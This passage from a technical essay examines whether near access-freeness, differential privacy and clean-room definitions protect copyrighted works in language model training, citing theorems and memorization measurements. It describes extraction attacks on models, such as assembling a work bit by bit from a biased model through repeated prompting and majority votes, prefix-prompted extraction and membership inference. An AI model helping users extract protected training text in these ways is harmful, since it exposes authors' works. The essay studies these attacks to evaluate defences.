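With the biased coin, a user recovers the whole dataset in order. In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues show that a user can also extract one particular work. In their Theorem 4.5, the user starts with a public description that narrows the candidates to a class of works without identifying the one she wants. She prompts the model with the description and a position, and the model is slightly more likely to answer with the work's bit at that position than with the opposite bit. As before, this bias can be made small enough to satisfy k-NAF for any k > 0. By repeating each question and taking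 the majority answer, the user recovers the work exactly, with a probability as close to 1 as she wants.

The same theorem gives a test of whether the work was in the training data. Someone who has the work asks the model for all its bits and makes an accusation only if every majority vote matches the work. If the work was in the training data, the test almost certainly detects it. If it was not, the answers are fair coin flips, and the probability of a false accusation over a 2,240-bit passage is 2^-2240. The number of questions is again polynomial. Saha and colleagues prove only that such a work, datasets and training method exist, not that an ordinary model with a small k would leak in this way.

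The obvious objection to all three theorems is that nobody would build a lookup table or a biased coin into a product except on purpose. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that near access-freeness is sufficient for non-infringement, so the objection fails there. Some developers are also dishonest, and Saha and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot audit a claim that a model is near access-free. The objection is stronger when the question is whether a well-meaning developer gains anything by using these algorithms. The theorems show her what to check, and her model may well pass.

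### What survives

The event bound still holds. If a model is k-NAF for a small fixed k, and a user sends one prompt that does not depend on the training data, the chance that the answer is substantially similar to the novel is at most 2^k times the chance for a model trained without it. Cohen accepts this and grants that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings.

With a fixed k, the protection also extends across many prompts, as long as the concern is a single answer that contains the passage. The probabilities for each prompt add up, so a million prompts at k = 0.1, each of which would lead the safe model to the passage with probability 10^-50, give a total below 10^-43. The biased coin avoids this limit only because no single answer copies anything and the user assembles the copy from the pieces, which few people will do by accident.

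But people normally ask for a story by describing its ideas, and a developer who uses CP-Δ would need to know k_x for each such prompt. With CP-k she can at least see the problem, because the draws keep failing. She could then set a limit of T draws and have the system decline to answer when it runs out, so the lookup table's user would get a refusal. The chance of returning any given text is then at most T · 2^k times its chance under each check model, which gives a bound of k + log₂ T bits on every prompt. With a threshold of 20 bits and 1,000 draws, the bound is about 30 bits.

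Vijayavallabh uses the same kind of counting for a simpler system, which draws n answers from the safe model itself, scores them by any rule, and returns one. An answer can be returned only if it was drawn, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the safe model. The bound is therefore log₂ n bits for the whole answer, regardless of its length or the prompt. With 64 answers, that is 6 bits.

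Even this system can leak over many questions if the rule that picks the draft is coordinated with the user, for instance by choosing drafts whose form encodes the protected text. Vijayavallabh calculates that with 64 drafts the joint guarantee still covers the median 50-token stretch after 38 answers, and suggests either capping the number of questions or picking drafts with a scorer that has never had access to the work. Every answer comes from the safe model, so adding drafts will not help with a task that the safe model cannot do.

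## Differential privacy and clean-room protection: what noisy training guarantees

Near access-freeness cannot stop a user from adding up small leaks over many questions, as in the biased coin example. Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one training item, and that limit holds however many questions a user asks. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. The argument for using it in copyright is that a model that would have turned out almost the same without a novel is unlikely to reproduce that novel. Cohen has turned that argument into a theorem, but its conditions are hard to meet.

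### The definition

A randomised training algorithm M takes a dataset and returns a model. Two datasets are neighbours if adding one item to one of them gives the other. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Because training is random, any set of possible models has some probability of containing the trained model. At ε = 5, adding one item, such as a novel, to the training data can multiply that probability by at most e^5, or about 148, plus an allowance of δ. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of items.

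The same limit applies to anything a user does with the model. Suppose she plans to ask it a thousand questions and then write a story. If her story would contain the coat passage with probability P when the model is trained without the novel, the probability is at most 148P + δ when the novel is in the data. This holds however many questions she asks, even if she inspects the weights. Abadi and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who knows the training procedure, has all the weights and may control the rest of the data. Differential privacy therefore bears on the claim that the weights are themselves a copy, which near access-freeness does not address.

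Differential privacy also requires randomness. Suppose a deterministic training algorithm returns different models for D and D′, and let S contain only the model for D. The probability that the trained model is in S is 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the inequality holds only if δ is at least 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The biased-coin model comes from a deterministic algorithm of this kind. Vyas and colleagues see an advantage of near access-freeness in the fact that their algorithms work with any training method and add no noise.

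Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, list further differences between near access-freeness and differential privacy. Near access-freeness lets the developer choose the safe model, whereas differential privacy always compares the algorithm with itself on a neighbouring dataset. Differential privacy also limits decreases in an output's probability, because either neighbouring dataset can serve as D. It is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine it from one finished model. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same original text is perfectly private, but it can violate near access-freeness if the chosen safe models rarely produce that text.

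The two conditions are still closely related. Averaged over training runs, a model trained with ε = 5 and δ = 0 satisfies the event bound of near access-freeness with k = 7.2 bits, since e^5 and 2^7.2 are both about 148. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also prove that some algorithms can be converted into differentially private ones. If an algorithm run on two independent samples of data returns models whose outputs differ on average by a total variation distance α, then a differentially private algorithm exists whose average output differs from the original's by about 2α/(1 + α), plus an error of order η that the developer chooses. The private algorithm needs more data, by a factor of roughly ln(1/δ)/(ηε). For ε = 5, η = 0.01 and δ = 10^-10, that is about 460 times as much, before constants and logarithmic factors.

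### Clipping, noise and accounting

Abadi and colleagues achieve the guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a modified form of ordinary training. Ordinarily, the developer repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight so that the model predicts the batch better. An unusual passage can produce a large gradient, and the model memorizes the passage if it comes up often enough.

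DP-SGD limits the influence of each example at every step. The developer draws the batch at random, so that each example enters with probability q. She computes a separate gradient g for each example and shortens any that is longer than a threshold C:

g → g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

She then sums the shortened gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the batch size and updates the weights. With C = 1 and σ = 4, the coat passage can move the sum by a distance of at most 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4.

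A single noisy step reveals very little, but training takes thousands. If the passage took part in all of 10,000 steps, its total effect could reach √10,000 / 4 = 25 standard deviations, and someone who saw every step could easily detect it. With q = 0.01 it takes part in only about 100 steps, and an observer does not know which ones. Abadi and colleagues devised an accounting method, the moments accountant, that takes advantage of this. For these settings and δ = 10^-5 it gives ε ≈ 1.26, whereas the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34. In the range their theorem covers, ε grows in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps doubles ε.

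*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google applied the method to a language model with a billion weights. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of text in each batch and σ ≈ 0.61, and obtained ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10. The noise at each step is smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make. Most of the protection comes from the size of the dataset, which has 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence takes part in only about one step in 25,000. The resulting model is much less capable than one trained normally.

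### What counts as one item

The guarantee covers one item, and the developer decides what an item is. In VaultGemma, an item is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A novel of 100,000 words has around 130,000 tokens, so it fills about 130 sequences, each with its own guarantee. That may be enough to protect the coat passage, which usually fits inside one sequence. The guarantee is much weaker for the novel's plot and characters, which are spread over all 130. Novels get thick copyright protection, which can extend to plot and characters, so a model that has learned these could infringe without repeating a sentence.

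A developer can choose a privacy unit larger than a single training sequence. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of protecting everything that comes from one source. The experiments used emails, grouped by sender, and book summaries, grouped by book. The average book had 52 training sequences and the largest had 266, while one email sender had 5,049. One method keeps at most a fixed number of sequences per source and relies on the general rule for groups of items. The other changes DP-SGD itself. Each batch is a random set of sources, and the developer averages the gradients within each source before clipping, so a whole book can influence an update no more than a single sequence could before.

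Vyas and colleagues note that privacy protects an individual, whereas copyright protects a particular work. Neither the sequence nor the author is therefore quite the right unit for copyright. For a novel, the matching unit would be the novel together with everything in the data that contains its expression.

### Ten copies

Suppose ten items contain the coat passage. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of eleven datasets, each a neighbour of the next. Applying the definition at every link, for m copies, gives

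Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This rule is called group privacy. With ten copies at ε = 5, the factor e^5 ≈ 148 becomes e^50, about 5 × 10^21. For the exact coat passage, which a model trained without the novel would produce once in 10^50 attempts, the main term is still only 5 × 10^-29. But the δ term also grows, and at δ = 10^-10 it exceeds 1 with six or more copies, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

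The δ term grows so quickly partly because the rule has to cover every private algorithm. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, computes the guarantee for DP-SGD directly, from the chance that zero, one, two or more of the copies land in the same batch. In a standard test setting, with δ held fixed, ε rises close to linearly with the number of copies, even when it reaches about 50. Under the general rule it rises exponentially, and for nine or more copies a widely used software library reported an infinite ε. Better accounting cannot make the growth slower than linear, though. Ganesh uses the number of copies times the single-copy ε as a lower bound, so ten copies at ε = 5 still give at least ε = 50.

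The VaultGemma team sampled some training documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate item. For a sequence repeated seven times, ε is therefore at least 14 instead of 2, and the factor rises from 7.4 to 1.2 million. Copies of the same text on other websites add further repeats.

### Blameless users and the clean room

A bound on how much the novel changes the model does not by itself bound copying, because a user can supply the passage in the prompt. Cohen therefore guarantees protection only for blameless users, and defines blamelessness by what the user would have done with a different model.

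The clean room comes from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives a team the functional specification of a rival's product but no access to the product itself. Any resemblance between the team's result and the original is then independent creation. Cohen imagines a similar clean room for every copyrighted work c, in which the same user, with the same knowledge and habits, works with a model whose training data contained nothing derived from c.

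Cohen defines "derived" by assuming a copyright dependency graph, with an arrow from one work to another if the later one stems from the earlier in a way that matters for copyright. For example, arrows run from the novel to its translation, its film script and a review that quotes the coat passage. Every work also counts as derived from itself. The scrubbed dataset, scrub(D, c), is the dataset D without the works derived from c.

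In this framework, a user starts with some side information, which can be anything, including a copy of the novel. She asks the model any number of questions and then produces one work. She is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work c and whatever her side information, she has at most a β chance in c's clean room of producing something substantially similar to c or to any copyrighted work from which nothing in D stems. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a κ chance of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work.

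The definition does not protect a user who types in the coat passage, or a reader who half remembers it and rewrites it, because either would copy it in the clean room too. But a writer who has never seen the novel and asks for a story about a widow would almost never produce the passage in the clean room, so if the real model gives it to her, the model is at fault. Cohen also proves that a tainted training algorithm cannot be clean, for κ up to 0.99, provided that authors can express some ideas in enough sufficiently different ways.

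### The theorem

Cohen's Theorem 8.2 shows that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is golden, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset can contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It can contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. A dataset that is golden today will normally stay golden, because expiring copyrights only relax the condition and nothing already in the data can stem from a future work.

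Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the dataset stems. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the dataset is golden, a β-blameless user's chance of copying is at most

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

The proof splits copyrighted works into those with something in the data and those without.

1. Take a work c from which nothing in D stems. Scrubbing D for c removes nothing, so c's clean room is the real world. The definition of blamelessness already limits the user's chance of copying any work of this kind to β in total.
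2. Take one of the N other works. Because the dataset is golden, scrubbing removes exactly one item, so D and scrub(D, c) are neighbours. Differential privacy covers whatever the user does with the model, so her real chance of copying c is at most e^ε times her chance in c's clean room, plus δ. Since she is β-blameless, that is at most e^ε β + δ.
3. Her chance of copying anything is at most the sum of the separate chances. That gives β for the works without a trace in the data and N(e^ε β + δ) for the others, which add up to the formula.

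Cohen illustrates the result with a novelist like Stephen King, who accepts a risk of only 10^-9 for his next bestseller, and someone writing a wedding toast, who accepts 0.1. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the factor multiplying β is about 30 million, so the novelist needs β of about 3 × 10^-17 and the toast writer about 3 × 10^-9. Cohen's rounder figures of 10^-15 and 10^-6 are larger than the formula allows. At 10^-15 the novelist's bound is 3 × 10^-8, thirty times his target, and at 10^-6 the toast writer's bound is 30, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

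Smaller datasets help in proportion. For ε = 5, the formula requires:

| Copyrighted works in the data (N) | β needed for a risk of 0.1, if δ = 0 | β needed for a risk of 10^-9, if δ = 0 | δ must stay below, for a risk of 0.1 | δ must stay below, for a risk of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-15 | 10^-4 | 10^-12 |
| 20,000 | 3 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-16 | 5 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-14 |
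| 200,000 | 3 × 10^-9 | 3 × 10^-17 | 5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-15 |

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^-6 or 10^-9. If so, the theorem can reassure the toast writer but is of no use to the novelist, even with a dataset of 1,000 works.

The δ term alone can make the bound useless. At δ = 10^-5, a common choice in experiments, Nδ is 2 when N is 200,000, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a blameless user. The weakness is real and not just a loose step in the proof. An algorithm could learn nothing and return a "model" that always prints one randomly chosen training item, copying somebody's work every time. If the dataset has 200,000 items, adding or removing one changes the result with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, so this algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10^-5. On datasets of fewer than 100,000 items, it would sometimes have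 to print nothing to satisfy the definition.

The factor N is probably too pessimistic. Cohen notes that a photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble Dr. Seuss's *Cat in the Hat*, so someone who wants such a picture should not have to count that book among her risks. If only 100 works in the data had ideas close to hers, a β of 10^-9 would give a risk of about 1.5 × 10^-5 at ε = 5. But a bound of this kind needs further assumptions about similarity and ideas, and Cohen does not prove it.

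The bound also does not depend on N when only one owner's complaint matters. By step 2, the chance that a blameless user copies the novelist's work is at most 148β + δ. This requires only her own novel to satisfy the golden condition, so careless handling of other works does not weaken it. In the total bound over all works, however, a few duplicated works can dominate. At ε = 5, a work with three items in the data contributes e^15 β, about as much as 22,000 works with one item each.

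### Golden data and users nobody can check

Ordinary deduplication looks for identical or nearly identical files. A golden dataset requires deduplication by protected expression, which is much harder. A film still and a fan's drawing may share no pixels yet both derive from the same character. The original may not be in the dataset, so the developer has to know about works she does not possess. She also needs a legal judgement on each doubtful pair, and 20,000 items make about 200 million pairs. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to pre-train a foundation model "hopeless".

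The theorem treats each work as one item. If the developer instead treats each 1,024-token sequence as an item, as VaultGemma does, a single copy of the novel adds about 130 items that stem from it, so the dataset is not golden even if it contains no duplicates.

Cohen suggests fine-tuning as a more promising use, since it needs less data, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma team warns that a base model may already have memorized material that private fine-tuning does not erase. The clean-room definition does not detect this memorization. Suppose the base model produces the coat passage whenever someone asks for a story about a widow, and the fine-tuning data contains nothing from the novel. Scrubbing that data removes nothing, so the clean-room model produces the passage too. A writer who innocently asks for such a story is then no longer blameless under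 the definition, and the theorem does not cover her. A developer who wants a useful guarantee also has to know that the base model is clean.

Blamelessness is even harder to check, because it depends on what a person would have done with a model that nobody trained. Cohen concedes that not even the user can check it. Cohen writes "I don't have a good answer" to the question of why people should be able to avoid undue influence from works they know, and notes only that people somehow avoid copying every day. That seems fair for most everyday writing, but it does not establish a β of 10^-9, since a failure that occurs once in a billion attempts would never show up in a person's own experience. Cohen's indemnification proposal avoids the question by making liability depend on the training data.

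### Access and similarity as games

Saha and colleagues start from the view that a model can itself be a copy, without relying on the concept of blameless users. They use two games between a plaintiff and a defendant to formalize what a copyright owner could prove by examining the model.

In the access game, the defendant tosses a coin to decide whether to train on the full dataset or on the same dataset without the items that share protected expression with the plaintiff's work. The plaintiff sees the model, her own work and the rest of the data, and guesses which dataset he used. This is membership inference, the statistical test of whether an item was in the training data. The defendant is safe to a given degree if every test with a low rate of false accusations also has a low rate of detecting real use.

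The similarity game tests whether the plaintiff can rebuild the work. The defendant trains a model on the full dataset, including the work. The plaintiff receives the model, the rest of the data and a prior, which is a probability distribution over what the work might be (for example, all stories that fit a certain description). She produces a reconstruction and wins if its distance from the real work is below a chosen threshold. The framework does not specify how to measure distance, much as Cohen does not specify how to decide substantial similarity.

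Proposition 4.1 of Saha and colleagues derives protection in both games from differential privacy. Suppose that at most m items share expression with the work, and that training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for groups of m items. Then:

- a test that accuses falsely with probability f detects real use with probability at most e^ε f + δ;
- a reconstruction succeeds with probability at most e^ε g + δ, where g is the success rate of the best single guess made without the model.

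The access bound is the definition of differential privacy applied to the set of models that the test flags. For the similarity bound, a model trained without the m items contains no information about which work the prior produced, so any reconstruction from it is a blind guess and succeeds with probability at most g. Including the m items raises this probability to at most e^ε g + δ. The published proof instead compares the model with one trained on a dataset in which another work's items replace the removed ones. This can change 2m items, which a guarantee for m items does not cover. Comparing with the model trained without the m items fixes the proof and gives the same bound.

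At ε = 5 the access bound is weak. It allows a test with a false accusation rate of 1 percent to detect every real use, since 148 × 0.01 is more than 1. At a false accusation rate of 0.1 percent, the detection rate is at most 14.8 percent plus δ. Ignoring δ, examining the model can multiply the odds that the work was in the data by up to 148. That could be ample in a US civil case, where the plaintiff need only show that her claim is more likely true than not. The game also covers only what the plaintiff can learn from the model. If the court orders the developer to disclose the training data and the novel is in it, the plaintiff has proved access, however much noise was added during training.

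The similarity bound is much stronger for a long text. If the plaintiff knows only the ideas of the coat passage, a blind guess matches 45 of the 50 words about once in 10^39 attempts. That probability is still negligible when multiplied by 148, so the bound is practically equal to δ. If she already knows 45 words and has a 0.1 chance of guessing each of the other five, a blind guess succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the bound rises to about one in 700 plus δ.

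The similarity bound also covers a user who can only send prompts, because she has less to work with than a plaintiff who holds the weights. It holds even if she is trying to copy, which Cohen's theorem does not allow. But Cohen's theorem allows the user to own the novel, whereas this bound requires a prior that leaves the work uncertain. For someone who knows the coat passage by heart, g is 1 and the bound gives no protection. Someone also still has to know that no more than m items share the novel's expression.

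Haviv and colleagues doubt that recovered text shows a copy in the weights, so they would dispute what a win in the similarity game proves. They call for a formal theory of "copyright attacks" that excludes using prior knowledge to reconstruct text from fragments. The plaintiff in the similarity game has such knowledge, which weakens her case if she wins. It does not weaken the defendant's guarantee, because a bound on a well-informed attacker also covers a less informed one.

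Saha and colleagues stress that outsiders can audit their conditions. A plaintiff can refute a claimed level of protection by constructing a test or a reconstruction that succeeds more often than that level allows. A failed attack is only weak evidence for the claim, since a better attack may exist. The success rates are averages over many training runs, with and without the work, but a plaintiff normally has only the one model that the developer released.

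## Bounds on memorization and reconstruction

Most released models have no privacy guarantee. Researchers have several ways to measure how much of a novel such a model retains, and these can give opposite answers for the same passage.

### Prompting with the opening words

The most common test, discoverable extraction, splits a training item into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester prompts the model with the prefix, normally using greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same output for a given prompt. The item counts as extracted if the model continues with the exact suffix.

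Greedy decoding can understate or overstate how often users will see memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. The true token was the most likely one for each of the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but only the second most likely for the 37th, so greedy decoding took a different token there and never got back to the text. Sampling each token from the 40 most likely produced the whole suffix 16.2 percent of the time. By contrast, a model that gives each word of the coat passage a probability of 0.9 always completes it under greedy decoding, but with random sampling it gets from the first 25 words to the last 25 only 7 percent of the time.

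Hayes and colleagues therefore work with p_z, the probability that one random draw gives the exact suffix. All of n independent draws miss with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the chance of at least one hit reaches p when

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

A 90 percent chance of generating the text at least once takes 14 draws for the Pythia suffix and 31 for the second half of the coat passage. A model trained without the novel that gave each word a probability of 0.1 would need about 2 × 10^25 draws. These numbers can be calculated without sampling, because p_z is the product of the token probabilities, and one pass of the text through the model gives them all. The number of draws could matter in court. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US judges to find a copy inside a model only if extracting the work is straightforward.

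Exact matching also misses near copies. In the Pythia example, the greedy answer failed the test even though it differed from the true text by an edit distance of only 13.6 percent of its characters, and a jury might well find the two similar. Hayes and colleagues extend their definition to count any output within a chosen distance of the suffix.

### Comparing models with and without the text

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum in training, and that a determined user can get a model to output almost any string. To separate memorization from prediction, one has to know what the model would have done if it had not been trained on the text.

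Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of an item x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[accuracy on x, trained with x] − E[accuracy on x, trained without x]

Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text. If models trained with the novel predict 45 of the 50 words about the coat, and models trained without it predict 10, the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

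Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores by training 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained with any given document and 300 without it. In a collection of news articles, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and an automatically generated item about stock options, which recurs with different company names, 0.04.

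Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave repeated text a low score to filter out stock phrases and common knowledge, but this is a problem for copyright. If ten reviews also quote the coat passage, a model trained on a random quarter of the documents that excludes the novel still has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of the reviews. If one copy is enough to learn the passage, the novel's score falls from 0.7 to about 0.04, although the models reproduce the passage as readily as before. The measure suits copyright only if the developer leaves out the novel and everything that quotes it, as in Cohen's scrubbed dataset.

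Morris and colleagues count bits instead of correct guesses. They compare the probability p(x) that the trained model gives a text with the probability r(x) from a reference model, and define unintended memorization as

log₂ ( max{p(x), r(x)} / r(x) )

The coat passage scores 158 bits when the trained model gives each word a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1. If the reference model never saw the novel, this is the same log-ratio that near access-freeness limits to k. For real text, however, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included all of the smaller model's data. If the reference model has also memorized the passage, the score is close to zero.

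Even so, an outsider may be able to detect that a text was in the training data. In some experiments, a simple membership test scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, on models from which prompting extracted nothing.

### Reconstruction robustness

Every test so far uses one particular method of extracting text. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines robustness against all attacks, including ones that nobody has invented. The similarity game of Saha and colleagues builds on this definition, so the attacker here also has the weights, the rest of the training data and a prior π over what the missing item might be. A training algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for that prior if no attack comes within distance η of the item with probability above γ.

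The limit depends on κ, the success rate of the best guess that ignores the model:

κ = max over guesses z₀ of Pr[ distance(Z, z₀) ≤ η ], with Z drawn from π

As in the similarity game, an attack on a model trained without the item can only be a blind guess, so differential privacy gives γ = e^ε κ + δ. The same reasoning applied to the attacker's failures gives a further limit. Her chance of failing without the item, at least 1 − κ, is at most e^ε times her chance of failing with it, plus δ, so her success rate is also at most 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ − κ). Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, combine the two in a single formula. With δ = 0, the coat passage gives:

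| What the attacker knows | κ | Success at most, ε = 2 | Success at most, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ideas (45 of 50 words must match) | 1.3 × 10^-39 | 10^-38 | 2 × 10^-37 |
| A list of 1,000 equally likely passages | 0.001 | 0.7% | 15% |
| A list of 100 | 0.01 | 7% | 99% |
| A list of 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 99.7% |

The same training run can protect a passage almost perfectly from one attacker and hardly at all from another. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that the values of η and γ mean little in isolation, because they depend heavily on the data distribution and the measure of error. Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that an algorithm robust enough against every attacker who has narrowed the item down to two candidates must be differentially private. Weaker privacy is therefore enough only if one can assume that the attacker knows less.

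Kulynych and colleagues use the state-level data from the 2020 US census, for which ε is 10.6 and δ is 10^-10, to show how much the assumption matters. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring something about a person by more than 99 percentage points. Their own bound lowers that limit to 52 points. Both figures assume the worst possible κ. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the increase is below 0.001 points.

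The single most likely item in the prior determines κ, a weakness of the definition that *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) describes. If the attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the missing passage is a stock condolence notice, κ is at least 0.01, and at ε = 5 the bound is 99 percent. A faithful reconstruction of the coat passage would be consistent with that bound, even though the passage is as hard to guess as ever. Applying differential privacy directly to the coat passage gives a much more informative bound, which limits the attack's chance of success to 148 times its chance against a model trained without the novel.

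### How loose the bounds are

The general formula depends only on ε and δ, and it can overstate the risk severalfold. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, computed the limit directly from the noise and sampling rate of differentially private training. They gave the attacker ten candidate images and kept ε at 4 and δ at 10^-5. When each image entered a training step with probability 0.01, no attack could pick the right one more than about 20 percent of the time, and their best attack managed 15 percent. At a probability of 0.99, the limit was 35 percent and their best attack managed 32 percent. The general formula gives a limit of 98 percent in both cases. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ noticeably in reconstruction risk.

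These tighter limits still assume an attacker who sees every noisy gradient during training and knows all the other data. A user who only has chat access knows far less, so the limits probably overstate what she could reconstruct by even more.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that reconstruction is impossible. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a model's weights into the missing image, and it failed against image classifiers trained with even modest privacy. The 2023 attack, which also uses the gradients, did better by orders of magnitude at large ε. The earlier attack succeeded on ordinary classifiers, including one on which a standard membership test scored only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. This result and that of Morris and colleagues show that neither membership inference nor extraction is a reliable substitute for the other.

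For long works, fairly weak privacy may be enough. Researchers often describe noisy training by a number ρ, which limits the information that the model reveals about one item to ρ nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. A ρ of about 1 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5. Balle and colleagues prove that, as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ),

γ = exp( −(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)² )

For an attacker who knows only the ideas of the coat passage, ln(1/κ) is about 90. The bound is 8 × 10^-32 at ρ = 1, 6 × 10^-18 at ρ = 10 and 0.3 percent at ρ = 50, where ε is near 100 and the model may offer no useful protection against membership inference. Limiting reconstruction without preventing membership inference suits copyright, which forbids taking a work's expression but not merely using the work as a source. But ten copies of a passage can shift the sum of gradients ten times as far, which multiplies ρ by 100, so a model with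 ρ = 1 for one copy has no guarantee left for ten.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, ask whether this scale is right. For an item made of d independent Gaussian numbers, they show that an attacker's squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error of guessing zero everywhere, which is 82 percent at ρ = d/10 and 14 percent at ρ = d. They also give an attack on linear regression, a simple model, that works once ρ is well above d. If the attacker knows that the data have only s independent directions, s replaces d and the threshold drops. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are alike, so its effective dimension is much smaller. The attack is for linear models only, and nobody has shown that the threshold is equally sharp for a language model.

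*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) reduces the noise needed by hiding only whether an item was replaced by another within a distance r. This could suit copyright. If the distance were small between two tellings of the same scene and large between different scenes, a model could learn the scene while the guarantee hid the wording. The difficulty is finding such a distance.

### Why accurate models memorize

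Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that, for some kinds of data, preventing a model from memorizing anything makes it less accurate. The argument rests on the long tail, the many kinds of example that are individually rare but together make up much of the data.

Suppose a developer trains a program to sort photographs under ten labels, using 10,000 photographs as training data. Half of all photographs belong to a few common kinds. The other half are spread over 10,000 rare kinds, each accounting for one photograph in 20,000, and the label of a rare kind cannot be worked out from the other kinds. About 3,000 of the rare kinds appear in the training data exactly once.

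For each of these kinds, the single photograph is the only clue to the right label, and a program that ignores it guesses correctly one time in ten. The 3,000 kinds will make up 15 percent of future photographs, so ignoring them adds about 14 points to the error rate. Some photographs that appear once are oddities whose kind will never come up again, but the program cannot tell which. Learning an oddity's label adds almost no errors, whereas ignoring a real rare kind adds many, so the most accurate strategy is to learn them all. A program that does so labels such a photograph correctly nearly always if it was in the training data and one time in ten otherwise, so the photograph's counterfactual memorization is about 0.9.

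Feldman's theorem states that a program's error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ times the number of once-seen training examples it gets wrong, where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ is 1 in 20,000. If every rare kind had a frequency of one in a billion, τ would be negligible and memorizing would gain almost nothing, so the conclusion depends on how frequent the rare kinds are.

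Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. If a program would predict a label correctly with probability 0.1 without training on the photograph, training on it at ε = 1 and a negligible δ can raise that probability to at most about 0.27.

Feldman's program, though, must memorize only a label, which with ten choices is 3.3 bits. In 2021 Gavin Brown and colleagues proved that for some prediction problems, every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in a large part of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. In 2024 Idan Attias and colleagues showed that for certain optimization problems, an adversary can identify a substantial share of the training examples used by any accurate learner.

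Haviv and colleagues identify two limits on what these theorems imply about copyright. Feldman's and Attias's results show that a model holds some information about its training data but not which information, so it could all be unprotected facts. Brown's result covers nearly all the information in the examples, but an attacker can recover it only if she already knows the distribution the examples came from. The theorems also concern specially constructed problems. They make it likely that a capable model retains something specific from its training data, but they do not show that it must retain anyone's sentences.

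### Bits per weight

A model's size limits how much it can memorize in total. Morris and colleagues measured the limit by training small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. With more strings, the total number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

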